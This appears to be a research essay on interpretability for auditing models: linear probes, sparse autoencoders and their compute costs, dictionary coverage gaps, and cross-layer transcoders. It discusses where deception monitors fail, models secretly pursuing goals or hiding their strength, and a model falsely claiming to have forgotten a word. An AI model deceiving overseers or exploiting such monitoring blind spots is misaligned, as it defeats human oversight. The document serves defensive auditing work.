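A shift in the data can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. One of the Gemini probes added up the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt. It wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of harmless long ones, presumably because a text of nearly a million tokens almost always contains something suspicious. Nobody would have noticed this before deployment without long test prompts.

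McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly with only 32 labelled examples from the kind of data the probes would face. With more examples, the probes outperformed a monitor based on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes still did poorly on a mental-health dataset for which the researchers had no such examples, and the researchers don't know why.

Auditors may have no real examples of the behaviour that worries them most. A developer is unlikely to have hundreds of confirmed cases in which its model secretly pursued a goal of its own. Auditors can use substitutes, such as a model told to play a liar, but the activations in real deception might differ. The probe could then score well on every available test and still miss real deception. Testers might not discover this failure before deployment, because they would need the same missing examples to detect it.

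### Sparse autoencoders on the same tasks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed likely to help with some of these problems. An SAE learns its features without labels, so a classifier built from them might need fewer labelled examples and be less likely to rely on irrelevant cues. But someone has to train the SAE first, which costs much more than training a probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they found the SAE features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a classifier on up to 128 of them. They compared these classifiers with five methods that worked directly on the activations, including ordinary logistic regression, which is the same type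 of classifier as a linear probe.

The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers as options slightly lowered average performance on the final test. An SAE classifier could score best on the validation data and then do worse on new examples.

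On average, SAEs also brought no improvement under difficult conditions where they had seemed promising, such as when examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a safety task. Linear probes again did better than SAEs, this time at detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike the training data. Because of this and related work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

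Spending more on a better SAE may not help much, either. Researchers often judge SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the 113-task study, warns that this measure may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

The alternatives to SAEs have also improved since then. On 12 tasks from the 113-task study, the best of Kramár and colleagues' newer probes had an average AUROC about 0.03 higher than the earlier logistic regression. They did not test SAEs, but the baseline for an SAE classifier is now higher. Careless training can cancel such a gain. Their own linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.81 on these tasks, against 0.94 for the earlier logistic regression, probably because they had tuned their training settings for larger probes. The linear probe in their Gemini tests may have had the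 same problem.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons give probes their main advantage, which is that somebody has already named the concept and labelled examples of it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that developers who overlook a dangerous concept will not train a probe for it. Investigators using an SAE might still notice a feature they did not expect.

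The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which SAEs helped researchers remove a bias from a classifier and find undesirable features in a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Each study examined a single case, and some compared the SAE with stronger alternatives than others did. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well on the bias task.

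Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to look for wrong labels and misleading patterns in their datasets, a task closer to an open-ended search. They found problems this way, but they got the same results without an SAE once they improved their simpler methods. In Anthropic's exercise with a planted problem, ordinary semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was also a strong alternative.

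These results don't rule out SAEs as a tool for discovery, because finding problems in a dataset is much easier than finding an unknown danger in a frontier model. If investigators find a suspicious feature with an SAE, they can collect examples of the concept it represents and train a probe to detect it. They would then need the SAE only for the search and could use the probe for routine monitoring.

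## Training sparse autoencoders on one layer or on all of them

Before investigators can search a model for features they didn't expect, someone has to train an SAE to find them. Training a large SAE on a single layer of DeepSeek-V3 with straightforward code would take nearly 2% of the model's pretraining compute. Training one on every layer would take about as much compute as pretraining. Better code can cut both figures to about a sixth, and smaller dictionaries need far less compute.

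### Collecting and storing activations

The auditors first run text through the finished model and record the activations at the layer they want to study. The text usually resembles the model's pretraining data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The same settings make a useful worked example for DeepSeek-V3, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

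Running 40 billion tokens through DeepSeek-V3 takes 2 × 37 billion × 40 billion, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.09% of pretraining compute and costs about $4,700 at $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single run produces the activations of all 61 layers, so the auditors need to pay for it only once if they can use or store them all.

Real runs are less efficient. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, collected activations from one layer of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Fast inference software merges unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks, so Goodfire's engineers had to write code to trace each activation back to its token. They reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, and ten such machines could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would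 cost just under $1,000. At the same speed, 40 billion tokens would cost about $13,000, nearly three times the estimate from FLOP alone but still a small part of the total cost.

The auditors then shuffle the activations, because tokens from the same passage tend to have similar activations and a batch taken in order would be repetitive. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled theirs in groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this.

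Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Eight billion activations from one position in the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes, at four bytes per number. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storing them also let the team retrain an SAE with different settings at any time.

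An outside auditor of DeepSeek-V3 might reach the opposite conclusion, that regenerating activations is cheaper than storing them. At two bytes per number, the activations for 40 billion tokens fill about 570 terabytes per layer, or 35 petabytes for all 61 layers. If rented storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, storing one layer costs about $11,500 a month and storing all of them costs about $700,000. Regenerating everything costs between $4,700 and $13,000. Google presumably pays much less than $20 per terabyte per month for its own disks, and its comparison depends on the model and the infrastructure.

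Auditors who don't store activations must train SAEs on them as the model produces them. Lieberum and colleagues say this makes sense when disk space is limited or when the best training settings are known in advance. Storing activations also requires fast disks, since training one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model meant reading more than a gibibyte per second. The Gemma Scope team had several training jobs share each stream of data to avoid reading it separately for every SAE.

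### Training the encoder and decoder

An SAE consists of two grids of weights. The encoder turns an activation into a score for each feature, and the decoder uses the highest scores to rebuild the activation. In the version that Gao and colleagues used, the calculation is:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and the list b is a learned offset. The encoder W_enc has a row for each of the n features, and the decoder W_dec has a column for each. The decoder's columns are the feature directions that the auditors want. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so x̂ is the offset plus k of these columns, each multiplied by its score.

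Training adjusts both grids and the offset to reduce the loss, which is the squared distance between the original and the copy:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The limit on active features matters because an SAE could otherwise combine thousands of meaningless features into an accurate copy. Earlier SAEs had no fixed limit. Their loss included a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores, which also lowered the scores of features that should have been strongly active. TopK avoids that problem but uses the same number of features for every token, however simple or complicated its context. The Gemma Scope SAEs give each feature its own threshold, so the number of active features can vary.

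### Removing dead features and checking the result

Some features stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90% of features died in some of their experiments. They also report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary were alive.

Dead features waste money because straightforward training code uses as much compute on them as on live ones. If 90% are dead, each useful feature costs ten times as much. To prevent dead features, Gao and colleagues initialized each feature's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights. They also added a second loss that trains dead features to rebuild whatever the live ones have missed, which increased compute by about 10%. Only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

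The 10-million-token rule could cause an audit to miss rare concepts, which may be what the auditors are looking for. A feature for a concept that comes up once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead, and the second loss might turn it into a feature for something more common.

To check the finished SAE, the auditors measure its reconstruction error on new text. They also replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues found that making this replacement in GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that from setting every activation at the layer to zero. Setting them to zero hurts the model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well.

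### What one layer and all 61 would cost

The encoder and decoder each contain n × width weights, so an SAE has about 2 × n × width parameters. Ordinary training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives:

training compute ≈ 12 × n × width × tokens

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula. Training an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens from one layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes 12 × 16 million × 7,168 × 40 billion, or about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP.

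This SAE would have 229 billion parameters, about six times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses for a token. It would train on only one token for every 370 in the model's pretraining, so it would take 1.7% of the pretraining compute. Training one on each of the 61 layers would take 102%.

Gao and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this work. Each training step contains six large calculations: the encoder's forward pass, the decoder's forward pass, and four that determine how to adjust the SAE. In five of them, nearly all the multiplications are by zero because only k features are active. They wrote GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that skip those multiplications. The encoder's forward pass still has to score every feature, because the highest scores can't be identified until all of them have been calculated. At best, training therefore takes a sixth as much compute.

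| Step for DeepSeek-V3 | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining | Cost at $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations from all layers, once | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 0.09% | $4,700 |
| One SAE, ordinary code | 5.5 × 10²² | 1.7% | $88,000 |
| One SAE, ideal sparse kernels | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 0.28% | $15,000 |
| 61 SAEs, ordinary code | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 102% | $5.4 million |
| 61 SAEs, ideal sparse kernels | 5.6 × 10²³ | 17% | $900,000 |

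An audit could easily need more compute than the table shows. The table assumes one SAE per layer, but auditors rarely know in advance how many features should be active at once, so they may have to train several versions. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. Training five versions for every layer of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5 times the model's pretraining compute with ordinary code, or 0.85 times with ideal sparse kernels.

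Gemma Scope also covers three positions in each layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the token's list after both have added to it. The table includes only the last. An auditor who wants to see which block produced a feature might need all three, at up to three times the cost.

Forty billion tokens may not be enough either. Gao and colleagues did not have the compute to train their 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving. On smaller SAEs for GPT-4, the tokens needed to reach that point grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Compute per token grows in proportion to n, so total compute grows as n^1.65 and roughly triples when the number of features doubles. They expect this pattern to break for very large SAEs, because each feature would otherwise have ever fewer examples to learn from.

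Small SAEs are cheap by comparison. A researcher can train six of them, each with about 16,000 features, on 200 million tokens from the smallest Gemma 2 model for about one dollar, including the cost of running the model. For the same work, the formula gives about $2.50 at the price used here, roughly two-thirds of it for running the model. Once the dictionary passes about 860,000 features, training a single SAE on DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary code costs more than running the model.

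### The SAEs that developers have trained

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so Gemma Scope used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about $100,000 at the price used here. The entire project took about as much compute as one SAE in the worked example. Gemma Scope's SAEs are much smaller. Together they have more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

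Google DeepMind released a successor in December 2025 that covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of its tools are transcoders, which reproduce what an MLP block does. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project used about 110 petabytes of storage and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Five SAEs of the size in the worked example would still have more parameters than the whole release.

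The technical report *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to about 256,000 features for every layer, and SAEs with a million features for only four layers of each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

| Models | Most features per SAE at every layer | Most features at selected layers | Source |
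|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 16 million, one layer | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 131,000 | 1 million, three layers | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | 256,000 | 1 million, four layers | McDougall and colleagues |
| Seven Qwen models, up to 35 billion parameters | 128,000 | None larger | *Qwen-Scope* |

These developers chose either a very large dictionary or complete coverage of the layers. Covering every layer would be affordable for DeepSeek-V3 too. Training SAEs with 256,000 features on all 61 layers, using 8 billion tokens each, would take about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP with ordinary code. That is 0.3% of pretraining compute, or about $17,000. The full set would cost as much as pretraining only if auditors wanted 16 million features at every layer, and whether they need that many depends on how much a smaller dictionary misses.

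The largest open model with published SAEs appears to be DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model built from the same base as DeepSeek-V3. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) announced two SAEs for it, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Because few independent researchers can run a model that large, Goodfire also published a database of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Goodfire has also published SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, according to its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

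Goodfire has also trained an SAE on the larger Kimi K2 Thinking, but its account does not mention releasing the SAE. So single-layer SAEs have been trained on trillion-parameter models, while the largest models with public SAEs for every layer are about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

### Other ways to cut the bill

With sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass uses the most compute. Mudide and colleagues reduce this with their Switch SAE, which splits the dictionary among several smaller SAEs and adds a router that sends each activation to one of them. With N equal parts, the compute per token falls by a factor of almost N.

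Mudide and colleagues tested Switch SAEs mainly on GPT-2 small, which has a width of only 768. With about a tenth of the compute, a Switch SAE often matched the reconstruction error of an ordinary SAE, but it needed more features, partly because different parts of the dictionary learned the same feature. When the total number of features was the same, Switch SAEs did worse than ordinary ones, and up to a tenth of their features were near-duplicates. Auditors using Switch SAEs would save on training but have to label some features twice.

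Switch SAEs and sparse kernels reduce different parts of the work, so their savings should roughly multiply. If both carried over in full to DeepSeek-V3, training SAEs for all 61 layers would cost about as much as training one SAE with ordinary code. That estimate is too uncertain to budget on yet, because the largest model tested was Gemma 2 2B. Switch SAEs also did noticeably worse on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

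Another approach, Group-SAE, trains one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers. Neighbouring layers often share features, because each layer only adds to the numbers in the token's list. If groups of five worked for DeepSeek-V3 and each SAE needed no more tokens than a single-layer SAE, the auditors would train 13 SAEs instead of 61 and pay about a fifth as much. However, a shared SAE could miss features that appear in only one layer of the group.

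Memory is a separate constraint. The usual training method stores each weight along with two running averages used to adjust it. At four bytes per number, the SAE in the worked example needs about 2.7 terabytes, enough to fill 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed for calculations. Storing each weight in two bytes and each average in one would reduce this to 12 GPUs.

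*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, is the most detailed test of this idea. It compares eleven ways of storing and calculating the numbers. With 262,144 features on a small Gemma model, the compact format used 45% of the memory and ran 1.41 times as fast. Combining this format with a method that recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them made a million-feature SAE fit on one Nvidia H100. However, that run lasted only 200 steps, and the quality tests only went up to about half a million features. At the reported speed, one GPU would need about three months to process 40 billion tokens.

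The compact format did badly on tokens that start a text, although it seemed harmless on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks. An auditor who checked only average performance would have missed the problem. These tokens have unusually large activations and were deliberately left out of the SAE's training data in the tests. With one-byte averages, the SAE's error on them was about 23 times as high as with full precision. Rounding the averages up or down at random, instead of always to the nearest value, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level and made training only 1.6% slower.

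Developers can also reuse an SAE after they change the model. McDougall and colleagues did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3, which Google had trained further to hold conversations. They started with the SAEs for the original models and continued training them on the chat models' answers. This sped up training, though they don't say by how much. If a tenth of the original tokens were enough, updating one SAE in the worked example would cost about $9,000 instead of $88,000 with ordinary code.

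This matters because the model users talk to has usually had such further training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models, and offers SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 instead. An old SAE may work well on a new version because most of its features still apply. But an auditor especially wants to know what the further training added, and a short update might leave the SAE with few features for those additions.

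## How many features a dictionary needs, and what it still misses

The cost of training SAEs depends mostly on how many features the auditors want. Larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts, but even the largest ones miss many concepts that the model has clearly learned.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. Amodei thinks even a small model might have a billion concepts. If Sonnet has that many, the largest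 dictionary's live features cover about 1% of them, whereas all 34 million would cover about 3%.

To check for missing concepts, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, which left about 13 without one.

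An SAE can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, it could represent New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. An auditor reading a list of feature labels would probably miss such a combination, and a dangerous concept could be spread over harmless-looking features in the same way.

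### The price of rarer concepts

Templeton and colleagues also checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The dictionaries usually had features for common concepts but not for rare ones. A dictionary with N live features had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens. Auditors would therefore probably need about a billion live features to find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

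A model can easily learn a concept that rare. DeepSeek-V3's training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens, so the concept would have appeared almost 15,000 times.

To capture a concept that is ten times rarer, auditors need ten times as many features and more training data. Gao and colleagues measured training tokens growing as n^0.65 for n features. At that rate, compute rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.65, or about 45. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE may need a fixed number of examples of each concept. In that case, tokens grow in proportion to n and compute rises 100-fold.

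The table applies both rules to DeepSeek-V3, starting from 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens with ordinary code. Each entry is a share or multiple of pretraining compute.

| Features per layer | One layer, tokens growing as n^0.65 | All 61 layers, same rule | One layer, tokens growing as n | All 61 layers, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.7% | 102% | 1.7% | 102% |
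| 160 million | 75% | 46 times | 1.7 times | 102 times |
| 1 billion | 15 times | 940 times | 65 times | 4,000 times |

The n^0.65 rule probably becomes too optimistic for very large dictionaries. With 16 million features and 40 billion tokens, a concept that appears once in 16 million tokens comes up 2,500 times during training. With a billion features and the number of tokens given by the rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would come up fewer than 600 times.

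Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all features in all layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They had studied only one layer, and thought it quite likely that they had missed finding all of its features by orders of magnitude. This was a judgement rather than a calculation, because they had no estimate of the total number of features and could not tell when they had found them all. They called the amount of compute untenable and hoped for SAEs that would need less of it and could learn rare features from less data.

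Training SAEs takes less compute than it did then, but full coverage would probably still take more than pretraining the model. If the savings from sparse kernels and Switch SAEs both carried over in full to DeepSeek-V3, then under the more favourable rule, 160 million features at every layer would take about three-quarters of its pretraining compute, and a billion would take about 15 times as much as pretraining. Full coverage would therefore take more compute than pretraining if a layer has a billion features, but might take less if it has far fewer.

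### What reconstruction scores say about coverage

Checking concepts one by one is slow, so researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it rebuilds activations. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as a power law in compute, and that adding a constant to the power law makes it fit much better. The error of larger dictionaries of the same kind would never fall below that constant.

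They also fitted a formula for the error of fully trained SAEs on GPT-4. For 128 active features per token, it comes to roughly:

error ≈ 0.18 + 2.1 × n^(−0.22)

An SAE that always output the average activation would have an error of 1. The formula gives an error of about 23% for 16 million features and 21% for 160 million, so a 45-fold increase in compute reduces the error by about two percentage points. Even an infinitely large dictionary would have an error of 18%, and doubling the number of active features lowers that minimum by only about 6% of its value. These figures are extrapolations, since Gao and colleagues fully trained only smaller SAEs.

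When GPT-4 ran on the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, it performed like a model with 10% of its pretraining compute. That figure measures how much worse the model's predictions become on average, not the share of its concepts that the dictionary covers. Ordinary text consists mostly of common concepts, so an SAE could miss every concept that appears once in a billion tokens with almost no effect on the score. It could also score much worse by getting the strengths of common features slightly wrong, even if the dictionary contains all of them.

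The result shows that the SAE loses information GPT-4 uses. It covers only one layer, and replacing the activations at many layers at once would probably degrade the model's performance more.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary adds features for some new concepts, but it also divides existing features into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two more specific features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

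Feature splitting can help an auditor who needs fine distinctions, but it uses features that could have represented rarer concepts and adds labels to write. It can also affect an audit's findings. Templeton and colleagues warn that some results might change if an SAE grouped detailed concepts about AI or dishonesty differently.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for lying and a specific one for lying about money. When someone in a text lies about money, both should be active. But training rewards an SAE for using few features, so the specific feature may come to represent lying as well, and the general one stays off. An auditor who watched only the general feature would miss these lies. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent.

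A larger dictionary can make absorption worse, because it has more room for specific features that take over part of a general one.

### The unexplained remainder

Researchers call the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Some of it is presumably ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tried to separate that portion from the rest, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

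The method predicted an SAE's error by multiplying the original activation by a single matrix. This should work well if the SAE misses whole directions in the activations, as it would if it had not learned the features there. On average, the prediction accounted for about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% depending on the SAE and the layer.

The other half, the nonlinear error, looks less like missing features. When the researchers trained new SAEs on it, the SAEs reconstructed it less well and produced features that were harder to interpret. With the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear error at the middle layers they studied stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary would reduce only the predictable part.

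Auditors can't simply dismiss the remainder as random noise, though Gao and colleagues mention noise as a possible reason for the floor in their own results. When the researchers who measured the nonlinear error put rebuilt activations back into the model, that error accounted for its full share of the damage. They reduced it somewhat by using the output of SAEs at earlier points in the model, which may be a better use of money than a larger dictionary at the same point.

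### Concepts that form curves

An SAE might also waste features because it represents concepts as directions, and some concepts have a different shape. For example, a model could represent the days of the week as points around a circle. An SAE can approximate the circle with a few features, then reduce its error slightly by adding more around the edge. If the concept is common, these small gains could outweigh the benefit of learning a rare concept.

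Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a curved concept falls as m^−β when the SAE gives it m features. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found by an SAE with n features grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was curved and all the others were simple. The SAE used so many of its 100 million features on the curved concept that it found only 3 million concepts.

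Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments give good reason to doubt it. The problem appeared when every point on a curved surface had the same strength. When the strength varied, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension. They also found few tightly packed features in SAEs for a Gemma 2 model. When two features in one of these SAEs pointed in nearly the same direction, one was usually dead.

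### Good scores with most features missing

Researchers can count how many features an SAE has missed only when they know the full list, as they do with artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from known features (3,200 in one test). When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs, the type Gao and colleagues used, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones.

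In an easier test with equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar method that lets the number of active features vary between tokens, explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

TopK's success may also depend on guessing well how many features should be active. In another artificial test, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active at a time and 23.4% with 50. Nobody knows the right number for a frontier model. Artificial data can't show how badly real SAEs do, but these tests are a strong reason not to treat explained variance as a measure of coverage.

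In real models, an SAE can also get an excellent score just by rebuilding the one direction that holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few unusually large values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

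They also trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features, meaning those whose removal did most harm to the model's predictions, had no match in another run. Of 50 features picked at random, about 27 would have had no match. An auditor who investigated the most important features first could thus spend days on features that another training run would not have produced.

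Delisle and Tan largely fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match. But across whole dictionaries the share stayed between 44 and 68%, so two audits of the same model could still produce substantially different lists of features.

Their dictionaries were small, at only four times the model's width. Some public SAEs also reduce the problem by rescaling the activations, and an earlier study they cite found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Auditors could train several SAEs and combine them, but they would have to pay for each one and remove the duplicate features.

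### Searching for rare dangers with targeted data

Developers can reply that an audit needs only the concepts relevant to safety, not the boroughs of London, and that many of those concepts are common enough for existing dictionaries to include. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, hiding one's strength and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Even in their smallest dictionary, the researchers found a feature they say they might not have thought to look for. When they asked the model to forget a word, it claimed it had, although it can't. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they set this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

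To find rarer concepts, auditors can change the data instead of enlarging the dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a chosen field. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that selecting suitable texts and changing the emphasis of the training objective both improve access to these concepts.

Training on text in which a concept is more common could greatly reduce the cost of finding it. Suppose a concept from weapons research appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, and the auditors collect a billion tokens in which it appears once in 100,000. If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found also holds for this collection, about 100,000 live features might be enough. Training SAEs of that size on all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3, including running the model, would take just under $1,000 of compute at $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Collecting and checking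 the texts would probably cost more than the compute.

The calculation assumes that only a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data matters. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was true because their data closely resembled the model's pretraining data. If a concept's frequency in pretraining also matters, perhaps because the model represents rare concepts more weakly, the auditors might need a larger dictionary or more examples.

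Auditors also have to choose a field to search. This requires less of them than a linear probe does, but it helps little against a danger in a field they never considered. Texts about deception also might not reveal a habit that the model acquired while learning to be a chatbot. To find such a habit, the auditors would need the model's own conversations, which were not in the data Templeton and colleagues used.

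## Tracing circuits with cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Auditors who have a list of a model's features still need to know how those features interact. To find out, they can train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a network that imitates all of the model's MLP blocks using features. Training one for DeepSeek-V3 with the settings Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take about 20% of pretraining compute. Tracing one short prompt would then cost less than a dollar of compute.

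### Replacing the MLP blocks

Circuits are hard to trace with SAEs. An SAE feature describes an activation at one point in the model, but an MLP block lies between that point and the next layer's features. The block is non-linear, so one feature's effect depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the block's output from its input, using a few active features in place of the block's neurons.

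A CLT extends the idea to the whole model. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used at Anthropic, the calculation for layer l is:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

Here x(l) is the token's list of numbers as it reaches the layer, a(l) lists the strengths of the layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the CLT's approximation of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its score passes a learned threshold. Training reduces the total squared error across all layers, plus a penalty for having many features active at once.

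Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to later layers because models often repeat or strengthen the same information many times. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

### What training a CLT costs

Each feature has one list of encoder weights, as long as the model's width, and one equally long list of decoder weights for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a first-layer feature writes to all L of them and a last-layer feature writes to one, so the average is (L + 1)/2. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this gives:

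training compute ≈ 6 × total features × width × (1 + (L + 1)/2) × tokens

The formula applies when every layer has the same number of features. If auditors keep that number constant for deeper models, the total number of features also grows with depth, so compute rises roughly with the square of the number of layers.

Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and the formula comes out about 5% higher for both.

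| Model | Layers | Width | Features | Tokens | Formula (FLOP) | Anthropic's estimate (FLOP) | Estimate as share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

Anthropic estimated these runs at about 210 and 3,844 H100-hours, assuming the GPUs reach half their maximum speed. At $2 per H100-hour, the runs would cost about $420 and $7,700.

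A CLT for DeepSeek-V3 would cost far more, because the model is wider and deeper. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. The table applies those settings and a more ambitious pair to DeepSeek-V3. The "sparse limit" rows assume the largest saving that Ameisen and colleagues think sparse kernels could bring, which is a factor of half the number of layers.

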